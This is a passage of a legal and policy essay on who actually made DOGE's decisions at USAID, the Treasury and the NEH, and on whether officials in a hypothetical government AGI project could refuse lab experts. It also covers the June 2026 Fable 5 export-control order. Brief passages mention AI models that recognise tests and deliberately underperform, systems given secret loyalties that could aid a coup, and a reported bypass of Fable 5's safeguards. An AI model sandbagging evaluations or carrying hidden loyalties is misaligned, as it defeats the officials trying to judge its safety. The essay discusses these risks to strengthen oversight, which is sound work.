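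The government's main evidence is a sworn statement from the same month by Joshua Fisher, who ran the White House Office of Administration. Fisher said Musk had "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself". The plaintiffs also say he had no such authority. The statement would matter more if Fisher had named the person who ordered the headquarters closed.

Two other men, Peter Marocco and Jeremy Lewin, may know who made the decisions. Marocco had the delegated duties of a deputy administrator at USAID. Lewin was DOGE's team lead there and also received the duties of a deputy administrator and of chief operating officer. If Lewin approved a step in the closure, he might have acted as a USAID official with the power to approve it or as a DOGE team member without that power. That could depend on when he received his USAID duties, and the plaintiffs wanted to question him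 and the others about this.

The government never gave Judge Chuang documents showing who had authorised the disputed steps. *Deposing the Sorcerer's Apprentice* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) reports that in February 2026 he took this as an acknowledgement that officials or advisers had given the key orders "orally, with no documentary record of the decisions".

His conclusion about how the orders were given is reasonable, but it doesn't establish who gave them, because either Rubio or Musk could have closed the headquarters with a phone call.

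### Tom Krause and the Treasury's payments

The Treasury dispute involves someone much more like the AI researcher. Press reports in February 2025 described Tom Krause as a special government employee who was still chief executive of Cloud Software Group, a business software company. They said he had taken on the duties of the Treasury's fiscal assistant secretary, who oversees the systems that send out most federal payments.

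If the Treasury delegated those duties to Krause, he had the formal power that Musk is said to have lacked, and the Justice Department could not defend his use of it by calling him a mere adviser. The questions would be whether the job made him an officer, whether the right person had appointed him, and whether section 208 barred him from matters affecting his company. Courts have not answered these questions in the main Treasury cases, which ended on other grounds.

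In one case, unions and an advocacy group challenged the DOGE team's access to the payment systems. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) describes the team's purpose as reviewing payments and recommending ways to prevent fraud and improve efficiency. That purpose sounds advisory, but it does not show what the team's members did once they had access.

On 5 March 2026, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled against the unions because they had not shown a "final agency action", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026). The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agencies in court, usually requires such an action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. A court could reject the claim on this ground without deciding who was in charge at the Treasury.

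New York and 18 other states made a more ambitious claim in their *Amended complaint for declaratory and injunctive relief* (2025). They alleged that a "DOGE-Treasury Engagement Plan" had changed the Treasury Department's long-standing process for reviewing funding requests. If DOGE staff could hold up payments that another agency had approved, they were doing more than looking for fraud.

A New York judge dismissed the states' case on 23 September 2026 without deciding whether that had happened. Law360's *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit* gives two reasons. The claims about DOGE's access to data were moot because DOGE had dissolved, so a ruling on them would have no practical effect. The states had also not alleged that anyone had ultimately cancelled money due to them. DiMella (2026), in *Biden-appointed judge hands Letitia James setback in latest Trump legal clash*,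 also reports that the judge found the case moot.

The second reason weakens the states' account more than the first, because it suggests that the cancellations they feared had not affected them. But the dismissal is not evidence that Krause or the DOGE team only gave advice.

Courts have let other cases over DOGE's access to data proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access* (2025) reports that Judge Denise Cote refused in December 2025 to dismiss a union's suit over federal personnel records, because OPM had not proved that its new policies would prevent further violations. EPIC, a privacy group, says in its press release *Challenge to DOGE’s Unlawful Seizure of Payment System Data Advances* (2026) that a Virginia court let its case over Treasury and OPM data go ahead in July 2026. These cases are mainly about who saw the data, so even a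 complete victory might reveal little about who controlled payments.

### Why sworn answers are hard to get

The NEH plaintiffs questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath in late January 2026, and ACLS lists all three deposition transcripts. The USAID plaintiffs wanted to depose Musk, Marocco and Lewin, but courts protect senior officials from depositions except in extraordinary circumstances. Without that protection, anyone who sued an agency could take up its leaders' time and question them about their private reasoning.

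Chuang doubted that the three men were senior enough for the rule to apply, since none of them had headed USAID and all had left the roles in question. He also noted that the plaintiffs wanted to ask who had closed the agency, when, and with what authority, not why. The government proposed written questions and depositions of lower-level staff instead, but it had never identified a junior employee who was present when the decisions were made. Chuang allowed the plaintiffs to depose the three men.

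On 4 March 2026 the Fourth Circuit voted two to one to block the depositions. Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk Deposition Blocked by Appeals Court in DOGE Fight* (2026) reports that the majority thought Chuang's court had "abused its discretion" in finding that the plaintiffs had no other way to get the information. Judge Quattlebaum wrote that the plaintiffs might still be able to justify the depositions later. Judge Gregory dissented, calling the order "a drastic and extraordinary remedy" that protected the only people who appeared to have the relevant information.

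The majority's approach makes sense if junior staff or written answers can identify who gave the orders. If they can't, it rewards leaders for leaving no written record. In 2025, Quattlebaum wanted better evidence from the plaintiffs. A year later he stopped them, at least for now, from questioning the people most likely to have it.

The Yale Journal on Regulation commentary makes a good argument for Chuang's side. Courts avoid questioning officials partly because they expect an agency to have recorded its decision and reasons at the time. Without such a record, that reason is much weaker. The commentary also warns that witnesses may by now have adjusted their accounts to suit the litigation, so depositions about who made the decisions would be a poor substitute for a record made at the time.

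Plaintiffs in Judge Chutkan's court have had even less evidence. The D.C. Circuit said in March 2025 that she had to rule on the government's motion to dismiss before ordering early evidence-gathering. She did not rule on the nonprofits' case until a year later, and then told them to submit a revised request for evidence.

Plaintiffs have sometimes been unable to publicly name the people involved. In the personnel records case, sixteen DOGE staff members were still anonymous when Judge Cote granted a request to unseal their names on 1 April (Cote, 2026, *Opinion and Order*). She refused to reconsider four weeks later (Konnath, 2026, *DOGE Unmasking Order Won't Be Reconsidered, Judge Says*). The administration also tried to get the Fox and Cavanaugh deposition videos taken down after they appeared online.

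The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency without suing over a particular decision, but it does not cover White House staff who only advise and assist the President. On 13 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute over a watchdog group's attempt to get information from DOGE, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access DOGE*. The case is part of a larger dispute over whether the Act applies to DOGE.

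Lower courts have usually decided whether the Act covers a White House body by asking if it has substantial independent authority. A group that wants DOGE's records to find out whether DOGE made decisions may therefore first have to show that DOGE had the authority to make them.

In June 2025, at an earlier stage of the dispute, the Supreme Court wrote that whether a body is an agency under the Freedom of Information Act cannot depend on its "ability to persuade". This resembles the Justice Department's distinction between authority and influence, though the Court was interpreting a records law, not the Appointments Clause. Even if the watchdog wins, it may not get useful documents, because the Act lets agencies withhold many internal discussions.

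### What a winning plaintiff could get

Proving that the wrong person made a decision may not be enough to reverse it. In a March 2026 opinion, Judge Chutkan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let the nonprofits' Appointments Clause claim continue but ruled that she could not review past grant cancellations or firings.

A federal grant resembles a contract, and under the Tucker Act, contract claims against the government for more than $10,000 belong in the Court of Federal Claims. The Supreme Court has recently treated direct challenges to cancelled grants the same way, because an order to restore a grant is in effect an order to pay money. An ordinary trial court can still strike down an unlawful grant policy, as long as it does not restore particular grants. A researcher who lost a grant might therefore get DOGE's guidance cancelled for the future but have to file a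 separate case to recover the money.

Fired federal employees generally have to take their disputes to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and their unions to a separate labour authority. The nonprofits couldn't bring a case before either body. Chutkan reasoned that Congress had probably meant to exclude outsiders from these disputes, even when the firings harmed them.

The plaintiffs could point to real harm, since one nonprofit's member had cancelled school trips to national parks because there were no staff to guide them. Chutkan also accepted that they could sue DOGE over cuts it had allegedly started, even if agency employees had "technically pushed the button". That ruling only decides who may sue, which is much easier to establish than who had the final say.

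She dismissed the nonprofits' claim under the Administrative Procedure Act because it combined many actions at sixteen agencies. Courts review particular decisions under that law, not an entire programme of cuts. The NEH plaintiffs avoided this problem by challenging one set of cancellations at one agency, which also made it easier to find out who had chosen which grants to cancel and who had sent the notices.

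The nonprofits could still win an order against future unlawful cuts by DOGE, as well as the cancellation of Musk's surviving policies. That order would have little effect if DOGE no longer exists. In Chutkan's case, the government had filed a sworn statement from Amy Gleason, DOGE's acting administrator, indicating that DOGE was still operating. By September, the New York judge considered it dissolved. Courts may disagree about what remains of DOGE because only its temporary organisation had a closing date.

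McMahon went further than Chutkan thought she could. She declared the NEH cancellations "without legal effect", permanently barred the government from enforcing them and ordered it to withdraw the letters. She did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The NEH has begun restoring them, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

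The two rulings are hard to reconcile. An appeals court could decide that withdrawing a cancellation letter in effect restores the grant, so the claim belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. The plaintiffs' best reply is that McMahon's order enforces the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's authority, and does not require immediate payment.

Even a ruling that survives appeal and restores grant money can come too late for some people. Several of the NEH plaintiffs had taken leave from teaching to work on their projects, and McMahon ruled 13 months after the cancellations.

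### The records that would have settled it

For the USAID headquarters, the most useful record would be a dated order naming the person who gave it. A one-line email from Rubio approving the move before GSA cancelled the agency's use of the building would probably have defeated the plaintiffs' claim about the headquarters. An email from Musk telling GSA to go ahead, with no USAID official copied, would have helped the plaintiffs almost as much as Rubio's would have hurt them. If someone gave the order by phone, a note from the same day listing who was on the call would have been nearly as useful as a written order.

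Lewin's appointment papers would show when he gained the power to approve actions for USAID. A written delegation to Krause would show which payment decisions he could make and whether anyone had to review them, and his ethics file would show which matters he had to avoid. Payment logs could show whether he or his team had stopped any payments.

This would require little extra work, because federal agencies already have to publish descriptions of their organisation and tell the public where to obtain decisions. For a major action, an agency could also keep the recommendation it received, the official's reply and any changes the official made. These records would show whether the official had approved the action before it took effect.

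A signed order does not always prove who made the decision, however. McDonald's name was at the bottom of the NEH's cancellation letters, so anyone who had only those letters would have concluded that the decision was his. The plaintiffs needed his emails and Fox's testimony to show otherwise.

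## Could officials in a government AGI project refuse their experts from the labs?

At the NEH, the right official's name appeared on a decision that someone else had made. Decisions in a government AGI project could also be governmental only in form, without anyone breaking a rule, if the official who signs them has no practical way to reject what experts from the labs recommend.

The government has not set up such a project, but several people have described what one might look like.

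### Who would decide, according to the proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government AGI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily by 2027 or 2028, and a few hundred of their researchers to move to a secure site. The government might employ them directly, but he thinks the Defense Department will more likely deal with the merged labs as it does with Boeing. In that case, most of the researchers would remain company employees, and only those who took government posts would be subject to the ethics laws for federal staff.

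Aschenbrenner wants a "sane chain of command", because he thinks no chief executive should control such a powerful technology alone. But he does not say who would approve a training run, release a system or shut one down. He suggests that the Senate confirm key officials, and admits that "scarcely any attention" has gone into working out the rest. He also does not say who would test the systems for safety. The testers would presumably come from the same few hundred researchers, since he mentions no other source.

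Aschenbrenner's political forecast has not come true so far. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by May 2026 the labs had not merged and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a government AGI project, though some of the forecast's deadlines have not yet passed.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expect something more gradual. Their *Soft Nationalization* (2024) lists thirteen groups of powers the government might use to gain control of the labs without owning them. Officials could work permanently inside the labs, or the government could hire key researchers and, in the extreme case, conscript them. A joint committee of officials and company managers, modeled on the War Industries Board of the First World War, could run a lab. The government could also require labs to get its approval for large training runs and give an agency the power to switch a system off.

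Cheng and Katzke do not recommend any of these powers or name the officials who would use them. An approval rule would mean little unless the agency had someone who could understand a training plan, and Cheng and Katzke do not say how the agency would find that person.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power. When several labs compete, people at one lab have the knowledge and the motive to expose wrongdoing at another. A single project would lose that check. It would also make it easier to give an AI system a secret loyalty to one person or group, which could help a small group carry out a coup. The paper does not discuss staffing, but its argument implies that officials might have to rely on the people who built the system to tell them whether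 it had a secret loyalty.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority. Before the project trained a larger model, used it internally or gave it new permissions, technical staff would have to present evidence that the step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Any technical worker could start a short pause, and the President could order a halt.

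| Proposal | Who decides on training? | Who decides on release? | Who decides on shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| *Soft Nationalization* | "Government", possibly through a licence | Possibly an agency that controls distribution | A federal agency, not named |
| Forethought | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | The board | The board approves internal use; release to the public is not among its main powers | Any technical worker for a short time, or the President; the board decides whether to resume |

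Even the most detailed proposal does not cover the decision the secretary faces in the invented case. Forethought observed in a 2026 note on an international AGI project that most proposals on this scale "stay very high-level".

### Five conditions for a real decision

A valid signature shows that an official had the legal power to decide. Five conditions should hold for the official to have had a practical choice as well. Existing law requires them only in part.

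**Unfiltered information.** The researcher could truthfully report that the system passed, with 7 dangerous answers against a limit of 10, without mentioning that a colleague wanted a limit of 5. Something similar could have happened in 1945, when a panel of four physicists advised the committee considering whether to use the atomic bomb. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that many Manhattan Project scientists disagreed with the panel and said so in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition. An official who heard only from the panel would not have known how divided the scientists were.

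Current law does not generally require an agency to pass dissenting technical views up to the official who decides. It does protect contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but that standard is hard to meet when experts disagree about how likely an AI disaster is.

Officials need a second source of technical judgment, because full test records do not help an official who has nobody to interpret them. Under the 2025 purchasing rules, agencies are to assign enough qualified employees to oversee contractors, but the rules do not apply to an expert whom the agency has hired as an employee.

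Even a good second opinion has limits. Suppose a lab reports that its system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An outside team reviewing the report might agree only because the system is not yet capable enough to do much harm, and might find that the lab's monitoring is weaker than the lab had suggested. The team might also doubt that its own tests would have revealed a greater danger.

An official with both reports would know more than one with only the lab's, but would still have to decide under uncertainty. The second team also needs its own methods, because if a model can recognise a test and deliberately underperform, two teams running the same test may both get the wrong answer.

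A second team is not much use if officials have to decide overnight. Aschenbrenner imagines leaders who have ambiguous safety results and are considering a three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. Officials may then accept whichever recommendation arrives first. No general law gives them a minimum period to decide whether to release an AI system.

A secretary who can only release the system or close the whole project will find it hard to act on a moderate doubt. Smaller refusals, such as asking for another month of tests or approving the system for use in only one laboratory, are easier. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Toyota, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production while colleagues deal with a problem.

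The project also has to be able to keep working after a refusal. If most of its engineers are on leave from the labs, they might respond by going back. The law lets the secretary refuse but does not protect the project if they leave. In *Andrade*, the appeals court treated final legal authority as enough.

**Public responsibility.** An official who expects to defend a decision before Congress has a reason to ask hard questions before signing it. Existing law does more to meet this condition than the others. The Appointments Clause makes the President and the Senate answerable for choosing the secretary, and agencies must tell the public where to obtain decisions. But the government can classify its reasons for releasing a system, and a court can demand an explanation only if someone has the right to sue.

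Of the five, the second source of judgment probably matters most, because without it an official can do little with extra time or information.

### The same signature, twice

Suppose there are two versions of the case. In both, the researcher runs the same tests, owns the same shares and makes the same recommendation, and the secretary signs the same one-page approval on 1 March.

In one version, all five conditions hold. The secretary receives the researcher's memo, all 1,000 test answers, and a note from a junior tester who thinks the limit was too high. Four permanent government engineers write 200 questions about what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model. The model gives dangerous answers to 12 of them, or 6%, compared with 0.7% in the researcher's tests. The secretary has six weeks to decide and uses three of them to have the project improve its security against theft. The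 project has other work and its budget does not depend on the release, so the secretary could still refuse. After signing, the secretary publishes the reasons and answers questions in Congress.

In the other version, none of the conditions holds. On 28 February the secretary is told in a one-page summary that the system has passed. Nobody else in the department can check it. If the system is not in use by 2 March, the project will lose its funding and its engineers will return to their labs. The secretary signs, and the approval is classified.

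The system might turn out to be safe in both cases, but in the hurried version the secretary had no real opportunity to find out whether it was and no practical way to refuse.

People who think an official's approval is enough would accept both decisions as the secretary's. They could still criticise the hurried one as bad government, but they usually rely on voters to punish the President for that, and voters would not know about a classified decision.

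People who think the real decision-maker must be properly appointed would accept the checked decision but might disagree with each other about the hurried one. On a broad view, the researcher effectively made the hurried decision and needed a valid appointment as an officer. The narrower test from the DOGE litigation is whether an authorised official approved the decision and was free to refuse. The secretary approved it, and the researcher threatened nobody. The pressure came from a deadline and a funding rule, which the Appointments Clause was not designed to address.

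People worried about divided loyalty would find both versions unacceptable while the researcher has $2 million in shares and no waiver. She breaks section 208 in both, even if government engineers check her work. If she had resigned from the lab and given up the shares, this objection would mostly disappear, even in the hurried version, but the secretary would be no more able to refuse.

Supporters of embedded experts would say they have the checked decision in mind, and would blame the hurried one on a shortage of government experts. But ten more people from the same lab would give the secretary more advice without an independent view.

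### The June 2026 export-control order

The government's main decisions about frontier models in 2026 concerned private companies' systems, not a government project, but they show where officials get technical advice when they have to act quickly.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, on 9 June. *The Once and Future Fable 2* quotes an Axios report in which a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected. On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that develops its own models, called officials about a report in which its researchers said they had got around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

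David Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Anthropic argued that the workaround was simple and that people could do the same with other models, but Fortune (2026) reports that this did not persuade officials. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived just after 5 p.m. on Friday, less than a day after Amazon's call.

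The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, offered to vetted organisations. The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

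Companies supplied the known technical arguments on both sides. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) traces the government's concern to the Amazon report, whose significance Anthropic disputed. Some outside security experts also had doubts. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Anthropic had given her the report, so her review was not fully independent. Alex Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)).

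Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*, Anthropic complained that the order did not specify the national security concerns. Both accounts could be accurate if the letter named a general danger but did not explain how these models created it. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analysed it, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone at the National Security Agency (NSA) or CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had checked Amazon's findings first.

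The June order meets some of the five conditions. Officials heard from rival companies, so no single lab controlled what they knew. They could also clearly refuse a powerful lab. But they acted in less than a day, and there is no public sign that the government's own experts gave a second opinion. Lutnick signed the letter, so the public knew who was responsible, though not the full reasons.

Refusing also had a downside for the government, because the order affected the NSA, which was using Mythos 5. If an agency depends on a system, its needs can make it harder to keep that system switched off.

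The Commerce Department let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic could then begin restoring access the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked the reported workaround more than 99% of the time. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile".

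This was nearly the reverse of the hurried approval in the invented case. Lutnick could say no, but an official can be as poorly informed when refusing as when approving. A government engineer could have spent a day trying the workaround on other models and told him whether Anthropic's main argument was true.

### The voluntary framework and the Clayton task force

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order requires national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary process for reviewing unreleased models. The government can access some models for up to 30 days before the developer releases them to other trusted partners.

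The order names the NSA's director as a decision-maker, but only on which models the framework covers. That is a narrower decision than whether a model is safe to release, which a voluntary process formally leaves to the company.

The government could also make its own technical judgments. The NSA has some of the government's strongest cybersecurity staff, and it is developing the test with the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA. According to Horizon, the Treasury is new to this work. OpenAI and others in the industry wanted a civilian agency to run the evaluations instead. People with industry ties had some influence over the order, since Sacks reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version.

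The framework is weaker on public responsibility. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The center calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Events in June give that criticism some support. Two weeks after Lutnick's letter, OpenAI said it would initially limit access to three GPT-5.6 models after talking with officials, although it did not want government access reviews to become the long-term default. If companies feel unable to refuse, the government in practice decides when they may release models, under rules the public cannot read.

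The third test is still in progress. In October 2026 Trump gave a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Clayton has a Senate-confirmed post and far more time than Lutnick had in June. But he is a lawyer who previously chaired the SEC, so the technical judgment will have to come from others. The government's report could give the President a view independent of the labs if the task force relies on the intelligence agencies' own specialists, but it may repeat the labs' assumptions if the task force relies mostly on their people.

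### Officials rely on experts everywhere

One objection is that these conditions are too demanding, because officials depend on experts in every part of government. The head of a drug agency cannot check every statistic in a clinical trial. The 1974 law that created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not require its five commissioners to have any particular qualification, yet they are responsible for the safety rules at every commercial reactor. An official's job is to weigh advice, ask sensible questions and take the blame if things go wrong. If a decision counted as the government's only when all five conditions held, many ordinary decisions would not qualify.

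This argument holds for most government work. But the nuclear commissioners have nearly 3,000 employees to oversee 54 power plants. If they doubt one engineer's advice, they can ask another, and neither is normally on leave from the company applying for the licence.

Officials in an AGI project might have few independent experts to turn to, because most of the people who understand the newest systems work or have worked at a lab. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a central project might recruit many or even most of the labs' employees. That would leave CAISI and a few small AI safety research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, as the main sources of independent expertise. Some of these also have ties to the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have both commissioned METR to evaluate their models.

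Academic researchers could replace some of the experts from the labs, but many do not specialise in catastrophic AI risks. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about these risks.

Secrecy would also remove some of the usual checks. Aschenbrenner expects the researchers to work in secure facilities under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave. Professors, journalists and competing companies can point out an ordinary agency's mistakes, but they could not criticise advice they did not know about.

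Finally, some mistakes would be hard to undo. An agency can restore a grant or withdraw a medicine, but it may not be able to recover every copy of a model that someone has released or stolen. If officials also have to decide within days, they may have no chance to learn from a small mistake before they face a bigger one.

An AGI project would not be the first to combine scarce experts, secrecy, urgency and irreversible effects, because the Manhattan Project did too. The shortage of independent experts could ease if the government hired and trained more of them. The case for special safeguards depends on how far these problems occur together.

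### Which safeguards would help

A Senate-confirmed decision-maker would make it clear who was responsible. One model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of nuclear weapons facilities. The President appoints up to five experts with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The Energy Department has to respond to their recommendations but can reject them. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could overrule the project, so its members would almost certainly be officers, and probably principal ones unless a confirmed official supervised them. A confirmed secretary might still lack the expertise to interpret test results, which is a reason to put technical experts on the board itself.

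An independent technical team would improve the decision more. Its members should be permanent employees with no right to return to a lab, and they should report to the decision-maker, not to the person running the tests. A 1983 National Research Council report on chemical and similar risks warned that separating the people who assess risks from those who manage them could harm communication. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a separate team is still justified for AGI because the stakes are so high, and suggests weekly meetings to share information. Recruitment would be the main difficulty, but the team does not have to match a lab's whole staff, because four good engineers with full access could find out a great deal about one release.

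Putting the reasons for a decision in writing would take little effort. Before signing, the official would record what the experts recommended, who disagreed, what the second team found and why the official chose one option over the others. The official's own staff should write this record, because a researcher could draft persuasive reasons as easily as a recommendation. Much of it might have to stay classified, but the responsible congressional committees could see it, and the public could at least learn that the official had made a decision. Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process "grounded in technical facts".

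Divestment, or giving up a financial interest, would deal with the researcher's shares, and it is worth requiring for anyone who tests a former employer's system. On its own, it would not give the secretary more time, better information or another expert to ask.

The government could also list the decisions that embedded staff may not make. The list would include approving a larger training run, releasing a system, giving it access to new networks and restarting it after a safety pause. It would also include setting the pass mark, because the researcher's choice between 5 and 10 dangerous answers determines whether the system passes. The rules already bar appointed experts and consultants from making final decisions on substantive policy, and a single list could extend limits to people borrowed from a nonprofit or hired by a temporary organisation, who may not be covered now.

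Embedded staff should probably still be able to pause a system briefly, because one of them may be the first to notice a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some risk that a worker will misuse this power, and would require increasingly senior approval for longer pauses. Someone from a rival lab could also gain from a delay. A one-hour limit would reduce the damage from a misused pause and still give a permanent official time to decide what to do next.
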